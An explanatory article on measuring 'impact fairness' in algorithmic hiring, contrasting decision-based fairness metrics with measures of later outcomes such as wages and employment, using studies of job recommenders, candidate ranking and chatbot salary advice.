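# Impact fairness: measuring what algorithmic screening decisions do to people's later lives

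## What impact fairness measures, and how it differs from fairness of decisions

Impact fairness is a standard for judging algorithmic decision systems by what their decisions later do to people. A system meets it if the benefits and harms its decisions cause, in jobs, pay or time out of work, are distributed fairly across individuals or groups. Most research on algorithmic fairness instead compares more immediate results, such as scores, errors and decisions. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that these statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people, and that researchers should also model the organisation around the algorithm.

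Hiring shows the difference. Applicants care about passing a screen because of what may follow, and many screens now use software. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany in which 94% of respondents used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates.

### From a score to a career

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, follows an invented job seeker called JS. She has children and a migration background and wants work in hospitality. Someone fills in her profile hastily for a shared recruitment database, so she drops in the rankings that recruiters see. Software that scores recorded video interviews fails to recognise her accent and screens her out. Few businesses interview her, and most of those turn her down. One finally takes her on through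 an agency, which guesses that she will accept the minimum wage. She does, and the agency keeps the difference between that and the mid-level pay the employer had agreed.

For example, the video software's low score became a recommendation against her, so she got no interview and no offer. She was therefore still looking for work when the minimum-wage job came up, and the next employer will see that job on her CV.

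Fabris and colleagues sort fairness measures into five kinds, which use data from different parts of this chain. Representational fairness concerns stereotypes, for instance in the wording of a job advertisement, so it uses data only from before JS applies. Process fairness concerns how the decision is made. In hiring research, that usually means how much a system could infer about gender or ethnicity from the rest of an application. Accuracy fairness compares the size of a system's errors between groups and requires only the score and some record of the right answer.

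Outcome fairness, the most common kind, measures nothing that happens after the software screens JS out. The name is misleading because "outcome" here means the decision a candidate would prefer, such as passing the screen. In one worked example about a fictional firm, the survey itself mistakenly describes a comparison of employees' wages as a view of outcome fairness, though its own table lists the same measure under impact.

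Only impact fairness covers what happens to people after an algorithmic decision. In the survey's definition, it "relates algorithmic outcomes to downstream benefits or harms for individuals". Fabris and Dennis (2024), a plain-language summary with the same title, gives the effort of applying and the expected salary as examples.

Of the 21 main measures in the survey's table, only one concerns impact. It is the Salary Difference, which compares the average wages of the jobs that a system matches to men and to women. Thirteen are outcome measures, which compare decisions or the scores behind them, while three concern accuracy, three process and one representation. Fabris and colleagues say impact measures are rare because they require the work of modelling the social and technical system around the algorithm. Data are also scarce. Of the 20 datasets they found, 11 describe the sourcing of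 candidates and eight describe screening. None covers the final selection, and the only one about people already in a job is synthetic.

The count depends on how they searched. They took papers whose titles combined a word for algorithms, a word for hiring and a word for fairness, then followed citations using a similar title filter. This search would have missed *Hiring as Exploration*. The figure of one in 21 therefore describes computer science research labelled as work on fair hiring, and studies of how hiring affects people may well exist under other names.

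### Equal rates, unequal consequences

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a system picks 40 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, is 40% for men and 30% for women. Demographic parity, a standard measure of fairness, requires the two rates to be equal, so the system fails it by ten percentage points. The impact ratio, another standard measure, is the lower rate divided by the higher, which here is 0.75.

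Now suppose 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the system picks 30 of those men and 24 of those women. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of selection. The chance is 60% for both groups, so the system satisfies equal opportunity even though it failed demographic parity.

Equal opportunity measures depend on which applicants count as "qualified". In the datasets that Fabris and colleagues catalogue, that label is often another person's opinion. Crowd workers judged whether people in YouTube clips should get an interview, and research assistants rated students in mock interviews. An equal opportunity figure computed from such data compares an algorithm's assessment of an applicant with a human's assessment at the same stage, and does not measure how anyone later did in a job.

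The legal term "disparate impact" can cause confusion because "impact" here means an effect on selection, not on applicants' later lives. US employment law separates disparate treatment, where an employer intends to disadvantage a group, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral has that effect whatever the employer intended. Under guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that interprets the statute, the warning sign is a selection rate for one group at or below four-fifths of another's. Lawyers also call such a shortfall adverse impact. Computer scientists borrowed "disparate impact" as a name for the ratio of the two selection rates, which is why the survey includes a measure with "impact" in its name among its outcome measures. An employer could have a ratio of exactly 1.0 without knowing what happened to any applicant afterward.

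Two systems can have the same impact ratio but affect people's later lives differently. Suppose two systems, Alpha and Beta, each pick 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women for interview, so both have equal selection rates and an impact ratio of 1.0. They pick the same men but different women. Alpha prefers women who have good prospects elsewhere, and Beta prefers women who have few. Suppose also that the later outcome is months in work over the following year, and that we could know how many months each person would work with the interview and without it.

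| | Men picked by both | Women picked by Alpha | Women picked by Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in work with the interview | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Months in work without it | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Gain per person picked | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gain averaged over all 100 applicants in the group | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Women gain a quarter as much as men from Alpha's interviews, and as much as men from Beta's. An auditor who only followed the selected people for a year would conclude the opposite. The women Alpha selects work nine months and the men eight, so Alpha would look good for women and Beta would look worse for them.

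Error rates may not show the difference either. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), based on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, notes that two algorithms with identical false positive and false negative rates can make their mistakes on very different people, with large consequences for welfare.

Li and colleagues came close to a real instance of this, using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They built a conventional model that picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of ending up hired, and an exploring model that also favours applicants whose chances are less certain, in order to learn. They estimate that 32% of the conventional model's picks and 27% of the exploring model's would end up hired, compared with 10% of the picks made by the firm's recruiters. The two models therefore look much alike to the employer,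 but Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of the people the conventional model would interview and 24.3% of those the exploring model would, compared with 9.4% of those the firm chose itself.

### What would have happened otherwise

No dataset contains the first two rows of the table above for the same person. Statisticians call those rows potential outcomes: what would happen to a person under each possible decision, whichever one the employer makes. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, write the relation as

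Y = W · Y¹ + (1 − W) · Y⁰

where W is 1 if the person gets the favourable decision and 0 if not. Y¹ and Y⁰ are the two potential outcomes, and Y is the one that comes about. The effect of the decision is Y¹ − Y⁰. Nobody can observe it for an individual, but researchers can estimate its average, either by assigning decisions at random or by comparing people who are alike in everything that influenced the decision.

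Kasy and Abebe also distinguish two quantities that are often both called "outcomes". They define merit as what the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, and the outcome as what the person affected cares about, such as income. Most fairness measures are based on merit, so they reflect the employer's aim. If an employer could predict perfectly who would be productive, and hired exactly those people to maximise profit, the result would be fair by definition under common measures, however unequal the resulting incomes. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, concludes that research should turn to the causal effect of automated decisions on the distribution of welfare.

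The two measures gave different results when Kasy and Abebe applied them to COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. They defined merit as reoffending within two years and the outcome as days in jail. They compared three sets of scores: adjusted scores, with one point subtracted for Black defendants and one added for white defendants; the actual scores; and a perfect prediction. Their fairness measure was predictive parity, which requires that the people flagged as risky reoffend at the same rate in each group. Predictive parity improved at each step, with reoffending rates for flagged Black and white defendants of 67% and 55% under the adjusted scores, 64% and 60% under the actual scores, and 100% for both under perfect prediction.

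Meanwhile the racial gap in average jail time grew from about 12 days under the adjusted scores to about 23 under the actual scores. Perfect prediction left the gap roughly unchanged, but it lengthened the average stay by 13 days and spread jail time much more unequally among individuals. These estimates assume that the score was as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features, which Kasy and Abebe themselves call a strong assumption.

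Employers' records are also incomplete because a firm learns how well someone works only if it hires that person, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which results are known only for the people selected. The problem already makes equal opportunity hard to measure, because calculating the share of qualified applicants who were selected requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows formally that disparity measures that depend on the true result cannot be recovered from such data without further assumptions.

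Li and colleagues could see hiring results only for applicants the firm had interviewed. Two of their three methods dealt with this limit as follows. The first looked only at interviewed applicants, and found that those with higher algorithmic scores were hired more often, while recruiters' preferences had little relation to hiring. This method avoids guesswork but doesn't cover applicants who weren't interviewed. The second inferred results for those applicants from interviewed applicants with similar records, which is valid only if recruiters didn't use information missing from the data. Li and colleagues thought this assumption realistic because the recruiters had little more than the résumé.

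Their last method relied on the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners. Some screeners were more lenient than others, so their interviews show how applicants fare when a stricter screener would have rejected them. Candidates chosen by strict screeners did no better, which suggests that the recruiters had no useful insight beyond what was in the data. When decision-makers do see something that the data omit, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can offer only partial answers, such as a range of possible values. To reach a single figure, it assumes that the recorded data explain whose outcomes went unobserved.

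For impact fairness, the missing information is slightly different. The firm's files do not record JS's year after her rejection, but a tax register or a survey could. No register records the year she would have had if the firm had accepted her.

### The general form, and what it needs

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, set out a general way to measure fairness by consequences. They give the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides, a utility: a number for how good or bad each combination of decision and result is for that person. For each group they then take the average,

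U(g) = E[ u(Y, D) | group g ]

where D is the decision, Y the result and E the expected value under a given decision rule. A last step compares the groups. An egalitarian version adds up the gaps between them, and a version after the philosopher John Rawls takes the utility of the worst-off group.

The familiar measures of decision fairness are special cases of impact fairness. If everyone selected has a utility of 1 and everyone rejected has a utility of 0, U(g) is the selection rate, so equal utility means demographic parity. If the average includes only qualified people, equal utility means equal opportunity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives the conditions for several other measures, including that the utilities must not depend on group. Comparing decisions therefore amounts to comparing impacts on the assumption that selection is worth the same to everyone.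 Gupta and colleagues doubt that assumption because rejection may harm a qualified applicant far more if she has few alternatives.

In their framework, as in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), Y is a fact such as whether a borrower would repay, and the analyst enters a value for each of the four combinations of decision and result. Everything the decision goes on to cause is packed into those four numbers. Potential outcomes bring it into the open:

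Impact on group g = E[ v(Y under the system) − v(Y under the comparison policy) | group g ]

where Y is now the later outcome and v is its value to the person. With a month in work as the unit of value and no interviews as the comparison, Alpha's impact is 1.6 for men and 0.4 for women.

Equal impacts may not be the right goal. If women start with worse prospects, equal gains preserve the difference, and Kasy and Abebe argue that unequal treatment may reduce inequality overall. Comparing groups can also miss a harm that falls on everyone. Narayanan gives the example of a screening tool that measures nothing relevant to the job, which demeans applicants by making them perform for it even if it rejects all groups alike. Reporting the impact on each group, as well as the gap between groups, would show such harms only if the chosen outcome captures them.

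To compute an impact at all, someone has to supply five things.

1. A later outcome. This is something that happens to the person after the decision, such as getting a job, earning a wage or staying unemployed.

2. A value for that outcome. A month in work may matter more to one person than to another, and Gupta and colleagues concede that people may contest any set of utilities. Surveys can help. Narayanan describes one by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between suffering certain crimes and spending various periods in jail, and so obtained a price for lost liberty.

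3. A causal link from the decision to the outcome. The link often runs through other people. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores, Narayanan reports, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than urban judges did. Nothing in the scores themselves would have shown that.

4. A comparison policy. The alternative to a system might be the firm's recruiters, a different algorithm or no screening. The choice matters most when places are limited, because one applicant's gain may then be another's loss, an effect known as displacement.

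5. A time horizon. Kasy and Abebe's step-by-step guide to auditing an algorithm asks for the other four in some form, and for the population of interest, but sets no period over which to count the effects. Fabris and colleagues show why the period matters when they return to JS. They imagine that engineers have repaired the hiring systems and that she now has the same chance of a job as anyone with her skills. Then a pandemic closes restaurants and schools. She loses her job, has children to look after all day and drops to the bottom of the rankings, and her chances fall further than those of more privileged applicants. An audit that ended before the pandemic would have found the system fair.

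## Job recommendations valued by wage and by expected gain

The Salary Difference, the one impact measure that Fabris and colleagues list, is the most direct way to link an algorithm's choices to a later outcome. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) ran the test it is based on in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*. The measure needs little data, but it treats a recommended job as a job obtained. A later index, developed with the French public employment service, also accounts for whether people want a job and can get it.

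### The wage of the nearest vacancy

Rus and colleagues used data from DPG Recruitment, a Dutch recruitment business. They turned 12 million vacancies and about 900,000 anonymised résumés into lists of 300 numbers with word2vec, a program that gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. The list for each text was the average of the lists for its words, so a résumé and a vacancy written in similar language had similar lists.

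For the wage test they took 10,000 of the résumés, 4,827 from women and 5,173 from men, going by first names, and 23,501 vacancies with pay information. They matched each résumé to the closest vacancy, noted what that vacancy paid per hour, and compared the group averages:

Salary Difference = average of w(v(i)) over men − average of w(v(i)) over women

Here v(i) is the vacancy closest to résumé i, and w is the hourly pay for that vacancy, not an average for the occupation. A positive result means that the jobs recommended to men pay more.

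Rus and colleagues ran the test on three versions of the texts:

| Version of the texts | Women's mean (€ per hour) | Men's mean (€ per hour) | Gap in means | Gap in medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.28 | 26.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Gendered words swapped for neutral ones | 25.19 | 26.14 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| After adversarial training | 27.06 | 27.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The original gap is about €1,680 a year. Everyone in the test got exactly one recommendation, so men and women were selected at the same rate and a demographic parity check would not have detected the gap.

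Swapping words such as "he" and "she" for "they" didn't help, because the rest of the résumé still revealed the writer's gender. A classifier given one résumé from a woman and one from a man could tell which was which 94% of the time with the original texts and 93% after the swap.

Adversarial training goes further by using three neural networks. The first rewrites the numbers that represent each text, the second predicts the person's gender from the rewritten numbers, and the third predicts which of 21 industries the person wants to work in. The first network is trained to make the second less accurate while still helping the third. This lowered the classifier's success rate to 82%, and the remaining wage gap of nine cents was too small to distinguish from chance.

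The gap shrank in 16 industries and grew in the other five. It shrank most in legal work, from €3.90 an hour to €0.19. In automation and internet jobs, a 24-cent lead for men became a €1.50 lead for women, and in human resources and training, a 28-cent lead for men became a 37-cent lead for women. Women's existing lead widened from 6 to 20 cents in design and from 42 to 86 cents in logistics. In education and research, a €1.39 lead for women became a €1.41 lead for men. Because some gaps favour men and others favour women, they partly cancel in the overall average. The gap in medians rose from 22 to 33 cents, so the result looks weaker for people in the middle of the pay range than the means suggest.

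### What a wage gap leaves out

The Salary Difference sets each person's utility equal to the advertised wage. This would be right if everyone wanted the job, applied for it, got it and then earned that wage.

Rus and colleagues could not check whether people wanted the recommended jobs, because they had no data on the quality of the recommendations. The closest substitute is the performance of the network that predicted people's preferred industries. It identified 37% of the industries that job seekers had chosen when it used the original texts, but only 21% after adversarial training. The training therefore removed some information about what people were looking for. Bad recommendations can still produce a very small Salary Difference. For example, a system that ignored résumés and recommended vacancies at random would have a gap close to zero.

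The measure also counts a job's full wage, however unlikely the person is to get the job. After adversarial training, the average pay of recommended jobs rose by €1.78 an hour for women and €1.06 for men, although the vacancies were the same as before. This can happen because any number of résumés can be matched to the same well-paid vacancy, even though an employer with one post will hire only one person.

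Actual pay may differ from advertised pay. JS's job paid minimum wage, but a Salary Difference would have recorded the mid-level pay that the employer had agreed to. The measure also leaves out what a person would have earned without the recommendation, so it cannot show how much anyone gained.

### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) consider together whether a job seeker wants a job, applies for it and gets it. They derive a value for each vacancy from a model of job search in which an unemployed person comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply.

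The derivation starts with the value of having the job. A job gives utility U + ε per period. U is the part that someone could predict from the characteristics of the person and the vacancy, and ε is a matter of personal taste that only the job seeker sees. Let V₀ be the value of staying unemployed and continuing to search, r the rate at which people discount the future and q the rate at which jobs end. Being in the job rather than unemployed is then worth

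(U + ε − rV₀) / (r + q)

which is the advantage per period, scaled by how long it lasts and how much the future counts.

Next come the costs. Applying takes time and effort, k, and a rejection hurts, R. If an application succeeds with probability p, the expected gain from making it is

p · (U + ε − rV₀) / (r + q) − (1 − p) · R − k

Multiplying by r + q, and writing K and L for the two costs k and R after that multiplication, turns this into p · (Δ + ε), where

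Δ = U − [rV₀ − L + (K + L) / p]

The part in square brackets is the minimum utility that makes an application worthwhile. The costs are divided by p, so a small chance of success raises this minimum steeply. Bied and colleagues call Δ the surplus, meaning the amount by which the job's utility exceeds this minimum before personal taste is counted.

The person applies if Δ + ε is above zero and otherwise moves on with nothing lost. The expected value of coming across the vacancy is therefore p times the average of Δ + ε, counting every negative case as zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with spread σ, this average has a simple form:

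Γ = p · σ · ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Bied and colleagues prove that recommending the vacancies with the highest values of the index Γ raises a job seeker's welfare the most, as long as she doesn't become choosier when the recommendations improve.

In an example with two vacancies and σ set to 1, the safe job has a hiring probability of 0.5 and a surplus of 0, and the long shot has a hiring probability of 0.1 and a surplus of 1.

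| | Safe job | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring probability p | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Surplus Δ | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the person applies | 50% | 73% |
| Chance that she applies and gets the job | 25% | 7% |
| Value Γ | 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 | 0.1 × ln(1 + e) ≈ 0.13 |

The long shot is the better job to have and attracts more applications than the safe job, but recommending it is worth less than half as much. If the costs K and L add up to 0.1, they raise the utility required by 0.2 for the safe job and by 1.0 for the long shot. The long shot therefore needs 1.8 more units of utility than the safe job to reach its higher surplus. If pay tracks utility, a wage measure and a count of applications would both favour the long shot.

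An application shows only that the expected gain was above zero, not how large it was. Bied and colleagues treat this as a case of the inversion problem, in which predicting what people do does not reveal what is good for them. The same problem affects much of the industry. They say Indeed's recommender predicts clicks and applications, LinkedIn's applications and saved jobs, and CareerBuilder's applications.

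How much the problem matters depends on how often people apply. The index can also be written as

Γ = p · a · [−ln(1 − a) / a]

where a is the probability of applying and σ is again 1. The term in square brackets is close to 1 when a is small and grows as a rises. If people apply to very few of the vacancies they see, the value of a vacancy is almost the same as the chance that they apply and get the job.

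### Two field experiments in France

Bied and colleagues tested the idea on job seekers registered with France Travail, the public employment service, in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. They began with two systems. The preference system, modelled on the service's own, scores how well a vacancy fits what the job seeker asked for. Occupation and skills each make up a third of the score, and the desired wage makes up less than 7%. The hiring system is a neural network trained on past hires.

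The two systems rank vacancies very differently. Bied and colleagues compared them for 60,299 job seekers in transport and logistics, with 18,873 vacancies to choose from. On average, the hiring system's top-ranked vacancy placed 2,027th in the preference system's ranking, and the preference system's top-ranked vacancy placed 4,403rd in the hiring system's. The median estimated chance of success was 6% for the hiring system's top-ranked vacancy and 2% for the preference system's.

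In March 2022 the researchers invited 102,314 people by email, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies from one of five randomly assigned systems: the preference system, the hiring system or one of three mixtures. The even mixture kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring scores and ranked those by preference. It did best on ratings and clicks. People rated its top two vacancies 0.24 points out of ten higher than the preference system's, and its click rate was 0.64 percentage points higher, from a base of about 4.2%. Differences in applications were small and mostly indistinguishable from chance. The 189,470 recommendations led to three recorded hires.

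For the second experiment, in June 2023, the team built two new systems. One predicts applications, and the other, called Vadore.2, predicts hires but also uses the application predictions and people's stated preferences. The team invited 150,000 people, and 30,973 took part. The new systems drew about twice as many applications as the preference system. The system that predicts applications also had the largest gains in ratings and clicks.

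Hires were too rare to show which system led to more of them. People applied to fewer than one in a hundred of the vacancies they saw, and most applications failed. The preference system produced 0.42 hires per 10,000 recommendations, and the reported rates for all six systems imply about 30 hires among 309,730 recommendations. One mixture had roughly three times the preference system's hiring rate, but the evidence for the difference was weak. Bied and colleagues reckon that a direct comparison of hires would need samples several orders of magnitude larger.

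They compared the systems through the model instead. They first checked whether people behave as it predicts, pooling both experiments and using the random assignment to identify cause and effect. People were more likely to apply when a vacancy fitted their preferences and when their chances were better. They estimated the combined burden of applying and being turned down at about 0.02 on a preference score that runs from 0 to 1. Because the model divides this small burden by the chance of success, a vacancy with a 2% chance would have to score about two-thirds of a point higher than one with a 6% chance to be equally worth an application.

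They then split the data from the second experiment in half. They used one half to estimate how the systems' scores relate to applications and hires, then used those estimates to calculate Γ for the vacancies each system had shown in the other half. They repeated this over 500 random splits.

| System | Chance of applying (%) | Chance of success after applying (%) | Γ (× 10,000) | Share of the best possible Γ |
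|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Hiring, other method (XGBoost) | 0.49 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Hiring, neural network | 0.44 | 1.38 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Even mixture of Vadore.2 and preference | 0.55 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 73% |
| Application | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 0.60 | 1.87 | 1.22 | 91% |
| Best ranking under the model | 0.66 | 1.94 | 1.35 | 100% |

The inversion problem appears here, but it is modest. The application system attracts more applications than the best ranking, but its recommendations are worth 17% less. Vadore.2 gets fewer applications than the application system, but its recommendations are worth about 9% more. Bied and colleagues warn that the difference could be much larger where recommendations have a stronger effect on whether people apply.

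Vadore.2's lead also calls for some caution. Its own score was the only one that clearly mattered in the estimates of who succeeds after applying. The measure of hiring chances therefore depends largely on the score Vadore.2 uses to pick vacancies, which gives it an advantage. The estimates also rest on only about 15 hires, half of a total of about 30.

There are three other limits on what we can learn from the index about people's lives. Everyone in the experiments received recommendations, so the experiments cannot show whether any system is better than none. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part. The model also ranks vacancies for each person separately, ignoring possible displacement when many people receive the same recommendation.

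### Comparing the gains of women and men

Γ measures welfare, and a system could raise average welfare while giving most of the gain to one group. One can measure impact fairness by using Γ as the value in the general formula for impact and comparing the groups. Bied and colleagues do not make this comparison and leave fairness to later work. The comparison could easily give the opposite result from the Salary Difference. If a system showed women the safe job and men the long shot, the women's recommended job would probably pay less, but their expected gain would be more than two and a half times the men's.

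Unlike the Salary Difference, the index also accounts for the person's alternative. Someone with poor prospects has a low V₀, so she gains more from the same job. The index would therefore distinguish the imaginary systems Alpha and Beta. But if employers discriminate against a group, its members' prospects fall, and a badly paid job then counts as a large gain for them. Comparing gains alone could make a system look generous to the people treated worst in the labour market.

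Nobody observes utility directly, so Bied and colleagues set σ, the spread of personal tastes, to 1 for everyone. This causes no problem when ranking vacancies for one person. But if tastes vary more among men than among women, a unit of Γ represents a different amount of utility in each group, and the two groups' averages can't be compared without further assumptions.

No one has yet published Γ by gender for the French system, but two earlier papers measured gender gaps in the jobs it recommends. *Toward Job Recommendation for All* (Bied, Nathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the system under its earlier name, MUSE. A fast first stage picks 1,000 vacancies for each person, and a slower second stage ranks them. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) audits a version that was trained on past hires and had no access to gender. It compares the top recommendations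 for women and men among all 358,682 people registered in one week of 2022. It then repeats the comparison for the 234,145 whose gender was not obvious from their profiles, adjusting for qualifications and for what each person had asked for.

| Women's top recommendation compared with men's | Everyone | Comparable people, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 2.3% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
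| Permanent contract | 4.0 points less often | 1.4 points less often |
| Distance from home | 0.5 km nearer | 0.4 km farther |
| Fit with stated criteria (0 to 1) | 0.028 lower | 0.011 lower |

Which column matters depends on how we treat people's stated preferences. The auditors think gaps that come from preferences may be justifiable, because a recommender that follows them serves its users. On that view, the adjusted figures are the ones that matter. But a woman may ask for shorter hours or a lower wage because she has to collect her children from school or expects employers to refuse higher pay. The adjustment then removes part of the inequality that an impact measure is supposed to find. The gap in the last row is harder to explain by preferences, because the jobs recommended to women fitted their stated criteria less well than the jobs recommended to men fitted theirs.

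The auditors also compared the recommended jobs with the jobs people applied for and got. Among people who found work, the adjusted wage gap was 0.5% in the recommendations and 1.0% in the jobs they got. In a smaller group with application records, it was 1.1% in the recommendations and 1.2% in the jobs people applied for. *Toward Job Recommendation for All* likewise found that the wage gap was about the same in recommendations as in hires. The system therefore does not appear to widen the wage gap relative to the existing labour market, but it falls short of equal pay because its recommendations reproduce some of that gap.

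The system was more accurate for women, placing the job that a person eventually got among its top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that it served women better, even though their recommended jobs paid less and fitted their criteria less closely.

Bied and colleagues then tried the same remedy as Rus and colleagues, training the system against an adversary that guesses gender. Among hired people with comparable profiles, the unadjusted wage gap fell from 1.2% to 0.1%. With the strongest version of the training, the top-20 success rate fell by 1.8 percentage points for women and 1.3 for men, so accuracy fell more for women. Bied and colleagues point out that if job seekers dismiss the new recommendations as irrelevant, quality falls and inequality stays where it was. The Salary Difference measure would still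 improve in that case.

### Pay gaps in chatbots' advice

Some job seekers now ask a language model what salary to request. Researchers can test this advice more cleanly than job recommendations because they can describe the same candidate twice and change only the gender. The Salary Difference instead compares different men and women, whose résumés may differ for many reasons.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran 86,000 queries about salary negotiation. In the first 6,000, a candidate for one of three professional jobs stated their gender and asked an open question about negotiating. Men received advice to aim $2,408 higher than women on average. The other 80,000 queries went to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four suggested higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3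 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares and relocation help for men. These differences closely matched the opinions of 500 American adults about which terms suit a caregiver and which a breadwinner. Born and colleagues argue that even if the rankings reflect what women and men tend to want, applying a group average to candidates who had expressed no preferences is statistical discrimination.

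Other tests found differences in the same direction, but their size varied more. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) asked four models, all since superseded, what opening salary a candidate should request in Denver. It varied the candidate's sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 pairs of candidates, 111 received significantly different advice; chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, set pay as the employer. Most set lower pay for women, but the gap across all industries was under 3 cents, well below the one in the US labour market.

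None of these figures is a difference in anyone's earnings. A candidate may ignore the advice, and an employer may refuse the request. Asking for more can also reduce the chance of an offer. In the French model's terms, it may raise U while lowering p, which could leave the candidate better or worse off. Born and colleagues cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation influenced what they got, and note that percentage raises compound the effect of a low starting salary. They did not test how users respond, and they say that establishing the effect on careers would require evidence on behaviour over time.

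## Ranking candidates for employers: being seen and being helped

The job recommenders above choose vacancies for people, but many hiring platforms rank people for employers. Employers pay more attention to the top of a list, and moving one person up means moving someone else down. Early work on fair ranking aimed to share out this attention among candidates, while a later approach aims to share out the benefit candidates get from it.

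### Sharing out exposure

Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, a recruitment agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal. One employee described working down from the top of the ranking until she had 30 qualified candidates. The next page might contain just as many qualified candidates, but they would miss out. A recruiter admitted getting distracted around the 20th CV.

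Researchers usually describe this with a position-based model, borrowed from web search. The model gives each place k an exposure e(k), the chance that an employer looks at the candidate in that place. One common choice is e(k) = 1/k, so second place gets half the exposure of first place and fifth place gets a fifth.

If an employer always sees the most relevant candidate first, a tiny difference in relevance can produce a large difference in exposure. Two papers from 2018 proposed to prevent this by making exposure proportional to merit:

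Exposure of i / Merit of i = Exposure of j / Merit of j

Here a candidate's merit is their relevance added up over all employers, and their exposure is added up in the same way.

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) raises two objections to this rule. First, nobody has explained why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than to merit squared or some other function of merit. Second, the rule ignores which employers see which candidates. A platform could show men to employers with well-paid jobs and women to employers with badly paid ones, and still give everyone the amount of exposure the rule requires.

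### From exposure to impact

Saito and Joachims define a ranking's impact on candidate i as

Impact on i = Σ over employers u, Σ over places k, of v(i, u, k) · P(i is in place k for u)

where v is what it is worth to the candidate to be in that place on that employer's list. The formula uses probabilities because a platform can vary the order from one occasion to the next, which lets candidates share the top place. In the paper's examples and experiments, v is e(k) times the candidate's relevance to the employer. Impact is then the expected number of employers who both see the candidate and find them relevant.

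Their main example has two employers, here called the hotel and the café, and two candidates, here called Ana and Ben. Only the candidate at the top of each list gets any exposure.

| Relevance | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| To the hotel | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To the café | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Merit (the sum) | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Ana is more relevant than Ben to both employers. If each employer sees the more relevant candidate first, she gets both top places and Ben gets neither.

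Under the exposure rule, Ana should get 1.3 of the two top places and Ben 0.7. Many splits would satisfy this, so the algorithm picks the one that gives employers the most relevant candidates overall. Replacing Ana with Ben costs the hotel 0.5 in relevance but costs the café only 0.1, so Ben gets all his exposure at the café. Ana is always first for the hotel and is first for the café 30% of the time. The impacts are

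Ana: 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95

Ben: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

A random order would put Ana and Ben first half the time each with each employer. Ana's impact would be 0.65 and Ben's would be 0.35, so the exposure rule leaves Ben worse off than a random order would. He would also do better in Ana's positions in the rankings, which would give him an impact of 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42.

Now suppose Ana is always first for the hotel and Ben is always first for the café. Ana's impact is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. If they swapped, Ana would get 0.5 and Ben 0.3, so neither wants the other's place.

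| Ordering | Impact on Ana | Impact on Ben | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| One employer each | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.32 |

Ana and Ben have equal exposure in each of the last two rows. Both do better in the last row because the employer who sees them is more likely to want them.

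### Envy-freeness and the product of impacts

The example illustrates Saito and Joachims's two conditions for a fair ranking. Envy-freeness means that no candidate would get more impact from another candidate's places in the rankings than from their own. Dominance over uniform ranking means that no candidate does worse than under a random order, and at least one does better. Saito and Joachims compare against random order because a platform could achieve it without any optimisation, so a ranking that leaves someone worse off than random order would actively harms that person.

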